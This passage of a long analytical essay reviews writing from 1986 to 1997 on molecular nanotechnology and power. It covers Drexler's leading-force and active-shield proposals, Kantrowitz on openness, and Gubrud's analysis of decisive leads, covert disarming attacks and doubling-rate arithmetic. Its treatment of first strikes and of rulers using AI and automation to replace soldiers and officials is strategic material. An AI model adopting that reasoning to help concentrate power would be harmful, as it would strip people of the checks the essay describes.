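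### Whether states spare people because they need them

Drexler gave no evidence that states had held back because they needed workers. His notes to the chapter cite articles on military robots and fault-tolerant computers, but nothing on labour, mass killing or the evolution of states. His claim about labour therefore has hardly any of the support that Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called for in the book's foreword. Minsky compared forecasting to building a very tall and slender tower, and said that each important step needed several separate supports.

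History supports the claim only in part. Germany captured more than three million Soviet soldiers in 1941 and let about two million of them die by early 1942, mostly of hunger, cold and disease. As its labour shortage worsened, it began to keep more of the survivors alive to work, much as Drexler would have predicted. But rulers may kill even people they badly need if they hate them enough. In 1942, German army officers in occupied Poland objected that the war effort needed its Jewish workers, and the SS went on to kill most of them anyway.

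The Nazi government also killed people it considered useless. In 1940 and 1941 it gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill patients. Hitler ordered a halt in August 1941, after the killings had become widely known and a Catholic bishop had denounced them from the pulpit. The government had not come to need the patients' labour. Historians disagree about how much the protests mattered. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients more quietly, with drugs and starvation, so public feeling may have restrained the government only a little.

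Rivalry among rulers can matter more than a state's need for workers. The Soviet Union needed workers in both 1937 and 1957, but it executed nearly 700,000 people for political offences in 1937 and 1938. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released most of the prisoners in the labour camps and never attempted killing on that scale again. They had lived in fear of Stalin, and none of them wanted a colleague to have the same power, so they arrested the head of the secret police, Lavrentiy Beria, and had him shot. The camps were also an economic failure, so the need for labour may have contributed to the change, but it cannot explain most of it.

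Retired people in today's democracies are a simpler test. They do little paid work and cost a great deal, but governments generally treat them fairly well. They vote, and most younger voters have parents and expect to grow old.

All of this makes the claim about labour look weak, but these other restraints also depend on people. Stalin's successors could arrest Beria because army officers were willing to do it. A court can stop an unlawful order only if officials obey the court. Even very bloodthirsty rulers have needed many people to do the killing. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, at least half a million people were killed in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes and clubs. The weapons were cheap, but the organisers had to find huge numbers of willing or frightened participants.

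Drexler's conclusion can therefore hold without his claim about labour. A ruler who no longer needed farmers or factory workers would still need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or choose another ruler. Replacing them with machines would require AI as well as nanofactories, and would weaken the constraints that law, public feeling and elite rivalry place on the ruler.

### How much of the case depended on AI

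AI was part of Drexler's argument from the start. He wrote that AI systems might serve as weapon designers, strategists or fighters, and that systems able to build better AI systems would cause an explosion of capability whose effects were hard to anticipate. In chapter 5 he distinguished technical AI, for engineering and science, from social AI, for dealing with human minds. He thought technical AI alone could give one side "a sudden, massive lead". Conquest depends mainly on technical AI, but eavesdropping on a whole population or replacing its administrators would also require some social AI.

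Drexler expected automated engineering and assemblers to speed each other up. Automated engineers would help design the first assemblers, and assemblers would then build much faster computers. He imagined a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that thought a million times faster than a human brain and used fifteen megawatts of power. Every ten seconds, it would do as much design work as a human engineer in a year.

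But Drexler was much less sure of AI than of assemblers. He believed that engineers could foresee machines based on known science, but not what scientists would discover. He thought the science behind assemblers was already known, whereas programming a genuinely intelligent machine would take new science, which put it "beyond firm projection". He suggested copying the brain instead. Molecular machines would study its neurons one by one, and engineers would then build a faster electronic version without having to understand how it thought. This method would first require very advanced nanotechnology.

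Drexler's claim that a state could discard its people relied on AI, the technology he had the least basis for predicting. In his 2006 letter, he wrote that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence still required new ideas. Since then AI has advanced a great deal, while nobody has built a nanofactory, the reverse of what his forecasting method would have led a reader in 1986 to expect.

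## 1986–1991: Drexler's proposals for managing the first breakthrough

Keeping an oppressive state from getting assemblers first means that someone else has to. Drexler called whoever got them first the "leading force" and expected a government or group of governments to control it. In chapters 11 and 12 of *Engines of Creation*, he asked readers to imagine setting its policy and worked out what they should do.

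Drexler expected the worst problem to come at the start, because a dangerous replicator would be much simpler to design than a system able to stop it, just as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system. For a time, people would be able to build the dangerous machines but not the defence. Most of his proposals are about getting through this period.

### Seven strategies

Drexler quickly dismissed personal restraint, in which researchers refuse to do the work, because others would carry on. He thought local laws against the research would be worse. Voters can stop research only where they have power, so the more such a campaign succeeded, the more likely a repressive state would take the lead. He expected local bans to be popular anyway because they work for pollution. A town can clean its own air by closing a dirty factory, but a country can't protect itself from nanotechnology developed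 elsewhere by closing its own laboratories.

Drexler found a verified worldwide ban more promising, and thought a similar ban on nuclear weapons might work. But he saw no natural line at which a ban on nanotechnology or AI could stop research. Nuclear weapons need particular isotopes of rare metals, which sets the work apart from other industry. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI, and each step brings medical, military or economic benefits. He also thought inspectors could not find violations. Reactors and nuclear weapons are fairly large, so inspection can at least limit the size of a secret force. Replicators are microscopic and software is intangible, so nobody could be sure that a laboratory, or eventually "some hacker in a basement", was not close to a breakthrough.

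The difficulty of inspection is the stronger objection. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The lack of a natural line matters less, because laws often draw arbitrary ones, such as speed limits. Drexler's own programme also needed a line between assemblers that anyone could program freely and those that made only approved things. That line could define a ban on the finished machine, but not on the research leading up to it.

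A country might instead try to suppress the research by force. Drexler thought it would have to conquer and occupy nuclear-armed rivals, and that even occupying only their laboratories would take about as much coercion as conquest. The conqueror would then have to give up its own research and watch the world forever. If it missed something, the threat would appear in a world where nobody had been free to work on defences.

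He also rejected an all-out secret effort by the democracies. He thought it would involve so many people for so many years that the Soviet leaders would find out. They might then suspect a decisive weapon and attack while they still could. He did not expect a balance of power to last either. In the past, a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but he thought replicators and advanced AI would make this impossible.

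Drexler had more sympathy for developing the technologies jointly with the Soviet Union. Engineers on a joint project share a goal and can talk in mathematics and diagrams, whereas in arms control each side tries to hinder the other and they argue about the meanings of words in two languages. The two countries had already flown a joint space mission in the 1970s. Verifying a ban would also require very close cooperation, because each side's experts would have to inspect the other's laboratories constantly. But he thought equal access to the technology might leave the two sides like gunmen facing each other with weapons drawn, their power balanced but each able to remove the threat by shooting first. A joint project also would not by itself deal with other countries, hobbyists or accidents.

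In the end Drexler combined parts of several strategies. Activists could help delay particular dangers until defences were ready. The democracies, which he thought were ahead in software and biotechnology, would keep a lead large enough to work carefully, because a leader afraid of losing might panic. They would avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory and invite the Soviet Union to take part. Even if it refused, the offer might reassure it a little. Unlike the Baruch Plan, this programme did not require the leader to give up its advantage at any stage.

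### Limited assemblers and sealed laboratories

The leading force would have a technology that could make almost everyone rich and cure many diseases, so it would be under great pressure to share it. Drexler proposed sharing it as "limited assemblers", which would make houses, cars or computers but could copy themselves only a fixed number of times, or not at all. Nobody could reprogram them without special tools that only assemblers could build. People who already had cheap goods would have less reason to steal an unlimited assembler or develop their own.

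Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers they could program freely. For them, Drexler proposed a thumb-sized "sealed assembler laboratory" that would plug into a computer. The user would move a simulated arm on the screen with a joystick, and a real arm inside the device would make the same movements with molecules. The work space would be no wider than a human hair but could hold millions of assemblers.

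Sensors surround the work space, and a small shell of composite material surrounds the sensors. The next layer is a peppercorn-sized shell of metal and oxidiser that acts as a demolition charge, followed by heat insulation, a thick shell of diamond composite and another layer of sensors. If either set of sensors detects a breach, the charge burns in a fraction of a second and heats the work space beyond the melting point of any substance, while the diamond contains the pressure. Wires have to pass through the layers, and a replicator might eat its way out along one. Drexler suggested making the wires from the most conductive material possible, so that any material that replaced them would raise the electrical resistance and reveal the replicator.

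*Unbounding the Future* (1991), by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, described a system of regulation based on these devices. A researcher in Texas could run experiments in a sealed laboratory in Maine. The laboratory's operator would keep the customer's work confidential but would have to assure regulators that only information left the laboratory. Once a design had passed a safety inspection, limited assemblers could make it cheaply for everyone.

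Sealed laboratories have a weakness, because a weapon design is also information. Drexler admitted in a note that people might use the laboratories to develop machines that make assemblers, even machines that someone could build without already having an assembler. The seal therefore protects better against accidents than against governments. A government with an unlimited assembler could design a weapon in a sealed laboratory and build it elsewhere.

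Approving products would also give the regulators a great deal of power. Without redesigning the safety system, a government could use it to censor critics by keeping radio transmitters off the list of approved products. If limited assemblers had replaced most factories, the critics would struggle to get a transmitter.

The leading force would also hide how it had made the first assemblers. Drexler expected crude protein machines to build these assemblers and then become obsolete, so hiding the protein designs would not hold back later work. Each team would know only its own part of the process, much as no single person had known how to get to the Moon. He first suggested destroying the records, but in a note he said he preferred storing them securely because they would be historic documents.

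Drexler did not expect secrecy and restricted machines to work for long, only to allow time to develop a defence. Other people would rediscover the methods, and he thought that only universal policing "on a totalitarian scale" could stop them indefinitely. If anything like a modern government did the policing, it would be roughly as dangerous as the spread of the technology it was meant to prevent.

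### A defence that cannot attack

Drexler called that defence an "active shield", an automated system that would protect people without threatening anyone. His example was missile defence. A satellite that can shoot down missiles can usually also destroy an opponent's satellites or stop it from launching new ones, so each side's defences frighten the other. He imagined satellites that would fire only when they detected a mass launch, such as a thousand missiles at once, and could not tell which side had launched them. They could not enforce a blockade, because they would ignore a single rocket. Their owner's generals would have no day-to-day command of them. The system would give both sides some protection, as a mountain range does. Even if it stopped only half the missiles, Drexler argued, it would be worth as much as an agreement to halve both arsenals.

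The other side would have to believe all this, so Drexler distinguished four levels of knowledge about a device: what it cannot do, what it can do, what it is, and how to make it. A quick look at a plastic box may convince you that it cannot fly or shoot bullets, and a demonstration may show that it works as a cordless telephone. You could trace its circuits to find out what it is, but you still might not know how to make one. He thought a rival would mainly need to know what a shield could and could not do. Inspectors from several countries could examine important designs, components and production steps without learning how to build the whole system.

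This works well for the plastic box, because it would need new parts before it could shoot. A satellite that already carries lasers might need only a new program, so inspectors would have to be sure nobody could change the program after they left. But a shield's opponents are intelligent and will look for attacks its designers did not expect. An owner who can update the shield to meet those attacks may also be able to turn it into a weapon, but if nobody can update it, somebody may eventually find a way past it.

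Drexler proposed preparing for nearly everything. If automated engineers worked a million times faster than human ones, the leading force could do a million years of design work in one year. He thought this might be enough to find a reliable defence against every physically possible threat. The argument depends heavily on AI, which he considered much harder to predict than assemblers.

The shield against replicators would consist of nanomachines that worked somewhat like white blood cells. Engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would compete inside sealed laboratories, some inventing threats and others defences. The leading force would later test the best shields in Earthlike environments in space. Drexler thought defence could succeed because living things had defended themselves against molecular replicators for a billion years, although they had often failed. A defender also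 has prepared positions, stockpiles and local knowledge.

But Drexler did not claim that shields would win an open-ended arms race between two powers with assemblers. He expected the leading force to have an overwhelming advantage for a while and probably to use it "to ensure that no opponents are allowed to catch up". Shields would then have to stop only what people could build in secret, without the resources of half a continent.

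That is hard to reconcile with Drexler's promise not to threaten any government's control of its own territory. To keep the Soviet Union from catching up, the leading force would have to stop work in Soviet laboratories. Drexler had rejected this as a way of preventing the breakthrough because it would require conquest. After the breakthrough, the leading force might do so with much less bloodshed, but the Soviet government would still lose control over part of its country. Soviet leaders who understood the plan would have good reason to fear it, even if the inspections were honest.

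### The greatest concentration of power in history

Drexler accepted that his programme would give the leading force enormous power. He wrote that nobody could stop the technologies, so people would have to cope with "a concentration of power greater than any in history". The programme could thus allow one group of governments to dominate everyone else, the outcome it was supposed to prevent.

He replied that limiting power was an old problem, and that liberal democracy had already partly solved it. The new institutions would need checks and balances and as much openness as their work allowed. Their aims should have "great built-in inertia", so that even opponents could have some confidence in them. The press, scientists and activist groups would help keep the institutions under control.

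Drexler thought that democracies suffered more from sloth and incompetence than from evil, and that good institutions could make up for incompetence. As evidence, he pointed out that no astronaut had died in space on the Moon missions and no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident. The Foresight Institute's *7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, from the early 2020s, is much less reassuring about nuclear weapons. It credits the world's survival partly to luck and to individuals such as Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who disregarded a false warning of five American missiles in 1983. Petrov's story was not public when Drexler wrote.

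Voters also cannot supervise a technology they do not understand. Drexler discussed the futurist Hazel Henderson's claim that complex technologies become "inherently totalitarian" because neither voters nor legislators can understand them. He thought that if she was right, the result would probably be disaster. He proposed public "fact forums" in which experts on each side would state their main factual claims and question each other. A technical panel acceptable to both sides would then write down what the experts agreed on and what remained uncertain, without recommending any policy.

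A fact forum could help if, say, engineers disagreed about whether a shield could fire at a single rocket. But it would have no power to make the leading force change the shield. Drexler intended this limit to keep experts from taking over political decisions. Enforcement would still depend on legislatures, courts and the officials who obeyed them.

His reply therefore deals better with mistakes and gradual abuse than with a determined seizure of power, which would be harder to stop once machines had replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. Institutions with fixed aims might prevent a new leader from misusing a shield, but would also make mistakes in those aims harder to correct. Even perfect checks within the democracies would give Soviet citizens no vote on what the leading force did. Drexler gave good reasons to prefer a democratic leading force to a dictatorship, but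 he did not show how everyone else could remove it if it went bad.

### Kantrowitz's case for openness

Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, invented the "science court" on which Drexler based his fact forums. He was also a founding adviser of Drexler's organisation, according to the Foresight Institute's *Arthur Kantrowitz, 1913-2008, Foresight Advisor*. In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989) argued that a democracy would become stronger by keeping fewer technical secrets, even if its rivals kept theirs.

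He took his title from the physicist Niels Bohr's saying that secrecy is the best weapon of a dictatorship but openness should be the best weapon of a democracy. During the Second World War, Bohr had tried to persuade American and British leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb, and in 1950 he appealed to the United Nations for openness, according to The Conversation's *Open science to fight big threats like the nuclear bomb*. Even Edward Teller, one of the chief promoters of the hydrogen bomb, quoted a version of the remark in *Secrecy in Science* (1987).

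Kantrowitz's argument depends on a distinction between ordinary errors, which anyone can correct without embarrassing powerful people, and "cherished" errors, which protect somebody's budget, reputation or political position. In open science, outsiders can attack a cherished error at meetings and in journals, but in a secret project the dispute usually becomes a political battle. This may not matter much for a small improvement to an existing weapon. But a big advance takes research and invention, so a project that cannot correct its errors will fall behind.

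He also thought secrecy encouraged corruption. Officials who see a colleague use secrecy to hide waste or win a dispute with another agency learn that it works. The habit takes time to spread, so a new organisation in an emergency can keep secrets for a while without much harm. He used this to explain the success of secret research in the Second World War.

Kantrowitz proposed open research programmes with no connection to the secret ones, rather than publishing everything. In the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, for example, engineers could keep the design of a particular decoy secret while other researchers openly studied how to tell decoys from warheads. He drew support from cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, had objected that open research would show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz pointed out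 that this assumed a few mathematicians working in the open would find things that those countries' secret agencies had missed, in which case American agencies might be missing things too.

*Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the evidence for Kantrowitz's argument about secrecy is thin. The post noted that private companies usually develop products in secret without failing in the way he would predict. One commenter added that the National Security Agency had probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important code-breaking method, years before open researchers, and doubted that agencies had become dramatically worse after decades of secrecy. Secrecy may well do steady harm, but Kantrowitz needed to show that the harm keeps growing.

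If he was right, Drexler's leading force would have to protect its lead and hide its early records long after the emergency had passed, and it might become more corrupt as it became more powerful. But openness would also be more dangerous than it was with the atomic bomb, because a country with a nanofactory could start making a weapon as soon as it had the design file, while a country with the plans for a bomb still had to get uranium and build huge plants.

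Kantrowitz listed nanotechnology among the coming technologies with military uses comparable to nuclear weapons. He defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. This definition allows a compromise in which the leading force publishes what a weapon can do but withholds its design file.

### Rivalry among friends

By 1991 the Cold War was ending, and *Unbounding the Future* no longer treated the Soviet Union as the obvious rival. The book's scenarios start with the invention of primitive assemblers and follow what different countries do next. In one, everybody welcomes the technology without reservation until a military research group builds a replicator that eats everything. The book calls this scenario absurd, partly because people had already published warnings.

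In another scenario, peace campaigners, threatened industries and trade unions all oppose nanotechnology, and the democracies pass laws to suppress it. By then, scientists have already published how to build primitive assemblers. Governments set up secret programmes because they cannot be sure that others have stopped, and extremists work underground. After some quiet years, an attack comes from somewhere beyond democratic control. To show how hard it would be to keep the tools from spreading, the authors mentioned an American school pupil who built a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms, for a science fair in the 1980s.

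In the scenario about rivalry, an isolated and defensive Japan makes the first machine that can position molecules, and keeps the details secret to protect its industry. A French laboratory soon follows, and then an American project with Department of Defense funding. The countries have been at peace for many years, but trade disputes have weakened their alliances. Military planners consider what the other countries could do, whatever those countries intend. They keep finding ways for a country with better technology to disarm all its opponents safely, by lethal or non-lethal means, and they see no defence that would be ready in time. No country is an obvious villain, but the commercial secrecy leads to an arms race in which each quietly prepares to strike first.

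This undermines an important assumption of Drexler's 1986 programme, that the cooperating democracies would act as a single leading force. Here they are one another's rivals, and elections within each country would not settle which of them should have the lead, or stop a government from acting out of fear that an ally would act first.

In the preferred scenario, the democracies cooperate. Their researchers publish openly and work together, so each country can see what the others are doing. Secret military programmes fall behind because their scientists cannot exchange ideas as easily. Together, the democracies have a decisive lead and block exports of critical technology to the remaining dictatorships. The scenario assumes the advantage of openness that Kantrowitz had argued for, so it cannot count as evidence for that advantage. It also leaves the dictatorships with a familiar reason to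 attack early or start a secret programme.

Drexler and his coauthors considered deliberate abuse, including abuse by governments, a greater danger than accidents. They warned that cheap manufacturing would make surveillance cheaper, and that "the watchers themselves often aren't very well watched". They wanted limits on surveillance but proposed no way to enforce them. They also quoted James Bennett, an entrepreneur and policy commentator, who wanted controls that did not create "an overbearing international regime". Later proposals for a single world administration faced the same difficulty.

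### Shields without a commander

John Robert Marlow (2004) attacked active shields more directly in *The Superswarm Option*, an appendix to his thriller novel *Nano*, calling them "seemingly suicidal". He understood them as weapons of mass destruction controlled by a non-human intelligence, which would have to be infallible. People might never manage to build an infallible one, and an intelligence that made a mistake or turned hostile could be catastrophic.

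Marlow proposed filling the air, the oceans and the ground with tiny machines that would take apart any hostile replicator. Each machine would constantly signal to its neighbours that all was well. If the signals in one place weakened or stopped, the machines around it would attack from every side and multiply. The swarm would have no headquarters for an enemy to capture, and healthy parts of it would attack any part that malfunctioned. The machines would follow fixed programs or perhaps learn, but they would not be truly intelligent, so Marlow thought them incapable of hostile intent.

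He acknowledged that people could not build the swarm until they had working nanotechnology, by which time the danger would already exist. In the meantime, he suggested putting the first laboratories in remote places, each with a fusion bomb set to destroy it if replicators escaped. He also acknowledged that if the swarm itself went wrong on a large scale, the disaster would begin everywhere at once. He called the plan "clearly insane" but thought that doing without it was probably more so, and he offered it for discussion and improvement.

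Marlow believed an instant response was essential because runaway replicators would spread so fast. Freitas's estimates, which run from about a month to many months for some versions, suggest there might be more time. The superswarm also does little about tyranny. It has no central command once it is running, but somebody has to write the program and decide what counts as hostile. If that person lists a rival country's nanofactories as hostile, billions of independent machines will attack them. If every machine runs the same faulty program, there may be no working machines left to stop the rest.

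The Foresight Institute later tried to deal with this by proposing "multipolar active shields", a system whose parts would monitor each other as well as the public. If one part went wrong, the others would together be strong enough to stop it. The institute rejected a single world government because powerful positions attract people who want to abuse them and because its failure could affect everyone. It also admitted that finding molecular weapons might take "almost unimaginable surveillance levels", and said people should do what they can to fight such a system before having to choose how to control it.

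Multipolar shields are a better answer to the concentration of power than the one Drexler gave in 1986. But they work only if no part can suddenly become stronger than all the others combined. Drexler had rejected a balance of power because he expected self-copying factories to make such a sudden lead possible.

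## 1995–1997: could one state gain a decisive lead and use it?

In November 1995 David Jeremiah, a retired American admiral, told the Foresight Institute's fourth conference on molecular nanotechnology that the technology's military uses had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons" to change the world balance of power. Jeremiah had been vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the American armed forces. *Nano-tech*, a later article on nanotechnology's risks, quotes his warning that regulation by an "uninformed policy maker" might hold back useful commercial work while people outside the rules gained "an irrevocable advantage".

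An irrevocable advantage would be much more than the United States got from the atomic bomb. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland considered whether any country could gain one in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the institute's next conference, in 1997. He concluded that a state far enough ahead could disarm all its rivals, but that no state was likely to get that far ahead. He expected the main danger to come from several roughly level countries, each afraid that another would pull away.

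Gubrud was arguing partly against the Pentagon. *Joint Vision 2010*, an official pamphlet of 1996, promised "Full Spectrum Dominance", and the military publicized the quick defeat of Iraq in 1991 as proof of a revolution in warfare. Gubrud replied that Iraq had fought without allies against a larger coalition whose technology was a generation ahead. He thought people who imagine future weapons tend to forget that the enemy may have them too. He was also unimpressed by programmable germs, one of Drexler's examples, because they would endanger their makers, would probably be easy to defend against, and would be useless against an enemy whose machines could fight without people.

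### How a leader might disarm a nuclear rival

A country that attacks a nuclear power has to expect nuclear retaliation. Gubrud thought that advanced nanotechnology could reduce this risk, partly by sheltering the attacker's population. Machines would dig deep tunnels with sealed air and water systems, and a new transport network might move city residents into them in a few hours. Because the digging machines could copy themselves, they might make room for everyone in only days.

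Building the shelters in days seems optimistic. Providing ten cubic metres each for 300 million people would mean removing about 8 billion tonnes of rock. Lifting that rock 300 metres in three days would take about 90 billion watts, on top of the energy needed to cut it. A few months would be more manageable, but the excavated rock would be impossible to hide, and Gubrud expected rivals to find such a project alarming. He added that a country without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, might build shelters without hostile intent and set an example that nuclear powers felt they had to follow.

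The leader would also try to shoot down whatever its rival launched. One warhead can destroy a city, so missile defence has to be nearly perfect. Nanofactories could make small, capable interceptors in almost any number. If each layer of interceptors stops nine warheads in ten, four layers let through only one in ten thousand. But this arithmetic assumes that the layers fail independently, and a decoy that works against the first layer may work against all four. An attacker can also set a warhead to explode when an interceptor reaches it, which may open a gap in the defence for the next warhead.

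Gubrud's other method was to disable the weapons before anyone could launch them. Machines the size of tiny insects would slip into the rival's territory and wait. At a set time, they would swarm over the weapons or quietly break some critical part. Governments tolerate some spying in peacetime, so a government that found a few of these machines would have to decide whether they were there to spy or to disable its arsenal. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, the German physicist Jürgen Altmann (2005) raised the same problem about micro-robots that engineers might build without assemblers.

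The nearest real case to a covert disarming attack is probably Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. It went undetected for months, but Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. An attack meant to disarm a nuclear power would have to disable nearly every weapon at once.

Submarines would be the hardest weapons to reach. Gubrud thought that small sensors would eventually fill the oceans and leave submarines nowhere to hide. Production would not be much of an obstacle, since a one-kilogram sensor for every square kilometre of ocean comes to about 360,000 tonnes, or eleven days' output for a country making a million tonnes a month. The difficulty would be spreading the sensors around a rival's submarines without the rival noticing and realising that its submarines were being targeted.

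### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

*Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel*, a later essay, takes a much simpler view than Gubrud did. It concludes that a country without nanotechnology could not resist even a small and otherwise weak country that had it, just as the Inca empire could not resist a far smaller number of Spaniards. But the Spaniards had many local allies, and the Incas had just been through an epidemic and a civil war. The Incas also had no way to attack Spain, whereas a country with a few hundred nuclear missiles could still destroy its attacker's cities, even if it had no nanofactories.

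Gubrud also expected that country to respond as it fell behind, by building more warheads, hiding them better and designing new ways to deliver them. He thought that China or India could build tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade with ordinary technology, and that a state with American resources could build hundreds of thousands. Radiation might be especially good at disabling nanomachines, so some states might build weapons meant to make whole regions too radioactive for them, which would also make those regions too radioactive for everything else. He thought that nanotechnology could therefore lead to far more nuclear weapons in the world.

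Gubrud wrote both that nuclear weapons would go on deterring attack and that deterrence would become obsolete. The two claims are compatible if they apply to different periods. He expected nuclear weapons to deter until nanosystems had reached "a very refined state of development". The leader's first machines would probably be slow, sensitive to radiation and able to work only in a narrow range of conditions. By the time it had refined them, other countries would probably have machines of their own. A country's lead is therefore likely to be largest when its machines are least able to defeat a nuclear arsenal.

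This is a good reason to doubt that the first country with a nanofactory would quickly conquer another nuclear power. But most countries have no nuclear weapons and would have to hope that an ally was willing to use its own to defend them.

### Why a lead would be short

No country had a lead in developing assemblers in 1997. Gubrud wrote that there was no race yet and that "no one is even close". Research was spread across universities and companies around the world. He expected a race to start once assemblers seemed achievable in, say, five years. He thought the United States, Japan and Europe would start ahead, and Russia, China, India and Israel would probably join.

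Gubrud also thought building the first assembler early would be very expensive. If its cost halves every year, as ordinary research produces better instruments and computers, a project that costs 320 billion dollars now would cost 10 billion in five years. A government could pay 32 times as much for a five-year lead, but a much poorer country could afford its own project soon afterwards. He doubted that any government without a frightening enemy would pay so much for something most experts did not believe in.

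A state that gained a decisive lead would have "at most a few years" to decide whether to impose a world order in which no competitor could arise or accept that it would soon face armed equals. The second choice might look worse every month as its advantage disappeared.

Gubrud doubted that a democracy would choose to attack. He thought politicians would lack the nerve to take on a country with a large nuclear arsenal and, without some immediate provocation, would probably recoil even from war with a big country that had already lost its nuclear weapons. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it turned out not to have, so elected leaders can start a preventive war when they expect to win easily. But Iraq was far weaker than the kind of country Gubrud was writing about.

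Even a small chance of a decisive lead could cause an arms race. A government that thinks its rival has a one-in-twenty chance of getting such a lead may feel that it cannot ignore the risk. Gubrud called this fear the most compelling reason to expect a race. Friendly countries might feel some of it too. Altmann pointed out that allies also compete in military technology, partly because a partner's politics may change.

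### Two kinds of stability

Cold War strategists distinguished two kinds of stability in a confrontation. It had arms-race stability if neither side could gain much by building weapons faster, and crisis stability if neither could gain much by striking first once relations had turned bad.

The second question depends on more than the number of weapons. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and it takes two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo. If every missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all 100 destroys 50 enemy missiles and has none left, while its enemy still has 50. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 enemy missiles with 20 of its own and keep 80. Each country starts with 100 missiles in both cases, but in the second, each government has a strong reason to fire first. Altmann called a situation highly unstable when both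 sides have strong motives for a pre-emptive attack.

Gubrud thought that nanotechnology would fail both tests. He expected arms-race instability because he thought a country with a few nanofactories and no army could soon have an enormous army. He doubted that countries would leave such a large gap between what they had and what they could cheaply make.

Some countries do leave a gap like that. For decades Japan has had the materials and skill to build nuclear weapons, and it has never built any. But Japan has American protection, and a neighbour that started building bombs would probably need months or years to produce many. Japan's restraint would be more dangerous if a neighbour could build an arsenal in a couple of days.

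### What a head start is worth

Gubrud supposed that the basic machines might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. Each generation a country missed would then put it at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. If both countries have equally good machines and one starts later, the ratio between them is

R = 2^(d/τ)

where d is the delay and τ is the time one copy takes. A four-hour delay is 16 generations, and 2¹⁶ is 65,536, so the country that started first would have about 66 tonnes of machines for every kilogram on the other side. Gubrud thought that even a ratio of a few to one might be enough to guarantee a successful surprise attack.

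The result depends heavily on how fast the machines copy themselves. If copying takes 10,000 seconds, as Drexler claimed in *Nanosystems*, a four-hour delay produces a ratio of only 2.7 to 1. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, has repeated an estimate that a 100-kilogram nanofactory could make its own weight in products in about three hours. At that speed, the ratio would be 2.5 to 1.

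Better machines can matter more than an early start, because the lead they give keeps growing. If one country's machines copy themselves in fifteen minutes and another's in twenty, and both countries start at the same time with the same number, the first will have 8 times as many machines after three hours and 64 times as many after six.

Nobody can keep doubling forever, though. Suppose each side starts with one kilogram and has enough raw material for about a million tonnes, or thirty doublings. The leader starts at midnight and the follower at four in the morning, and both double every fifteen minutes.

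| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:00 | 66 tonnes | 1 kilogram | 65,536 to 1 |
| 07:30 | 1.07 million tonnes | 16 tonnes | 65,536 to 1 |
| 09:30 | 1.07 million tonnes | 4,200 tonnes | 256 to 1 |
| 11:00 | 1.07 million tonnes | 268,000 tonnes | 4 to 1 |
| 11:30 | 1.07 million tonnes | 1.07 million tonnes | 1 to 1 |

The leader runs out of material at half past seven, and the follower catches up four hours later. If the leader means to use its advantage, it has to attack that morning. The follower knows this too and may attack first with whatever it has. So a huge but very brief lead could be more dangerous than a smaller one that lasted for years.

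This timetable ignores waste heat, which would change it a great deal. At Freitas's energy figure, the last doubling in the table would take about 60 trillion watts. If each country could instead spare the output of forty large power stations, enough to make a million tonnes a month, the leader would stop doubling soon after half past four, at around 350 tonnes. It could then add only about 1,400 tonnes an hour, and the follower would reach the same limit four hours later.

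The follower would stay about 5,600 tonnes behind, but this would soon hardly matter. By the end of the first day the leader would have about 27,600 tonnes and the follower 22,000. After a week the gap would be less than 3 per cent of the leader's total. A country with ten times the power supply could also build ten times as fast, so the size of the ordinary economy would again be important.

When energy is limited, two countries that already have nanofactories have much less reason to panic over a lead of a few hours. But a country that had a nanofactory a year before anyone else could spend a month making a million tonnes of weapons while its rivals could make none. The lead most likely to be decisive is therefore the kind Gubrud measured in years, rather than the overnight lead that the formula implies.

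### Fleets in the same water

Gubrud also expected trouble after the build-up, when countries would try to claim more material from the oceans and from space, where borders are unclear or do not exist. Their machines would end up side by side, and the distance between enemies would shrink as each side added more machines. Multiplying the number of machines in a fixed volume by eight halves the average distance between nearest neighbours.

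The attacker could order all its machines to fire at the same instant. A warning cannot travel faster than light, which takes nearly 70 milliseconds to go halfway round the world. A projectile moving at a kilometre per second needs only 10 milliseconds to hit a target ten metres away. Machines on the far side of the planet would therefore be under fire before a warning could reach them.

Each machine could still detect its own attacker and shoot back without waiting for orders. But a collision or a faulty sensor might then start a war that no government had chosen. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, later made a similar case that did not depend on assemblers. They expected weapons that select and attack targets without human control to spread, feed an arms race and make crises harder to contain.

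Gubrud's picture of crowded oceans is the most speculative part of his case. It would require rivals to keep building for a long time without fighting or reaching an agreement, and he himself doubted that such a peace could last.

### War machines that run themselves

*Nanotechnology and International Security* contains one of the earliest known uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud used it for AI systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. They would not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could do tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle.

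He thought such systems might create nearly the same dangers even if assemblers never worked. During the Cold War, the pace of the arms race had been limited more by people than by materials. Engineers got tired and went home, and populations resisted what he called "senseless wars". A fully automated system of factories and weapons could go into action "without delay or resistance". In principle, it could also copy itself, because machines would build and run the factories that make machines.

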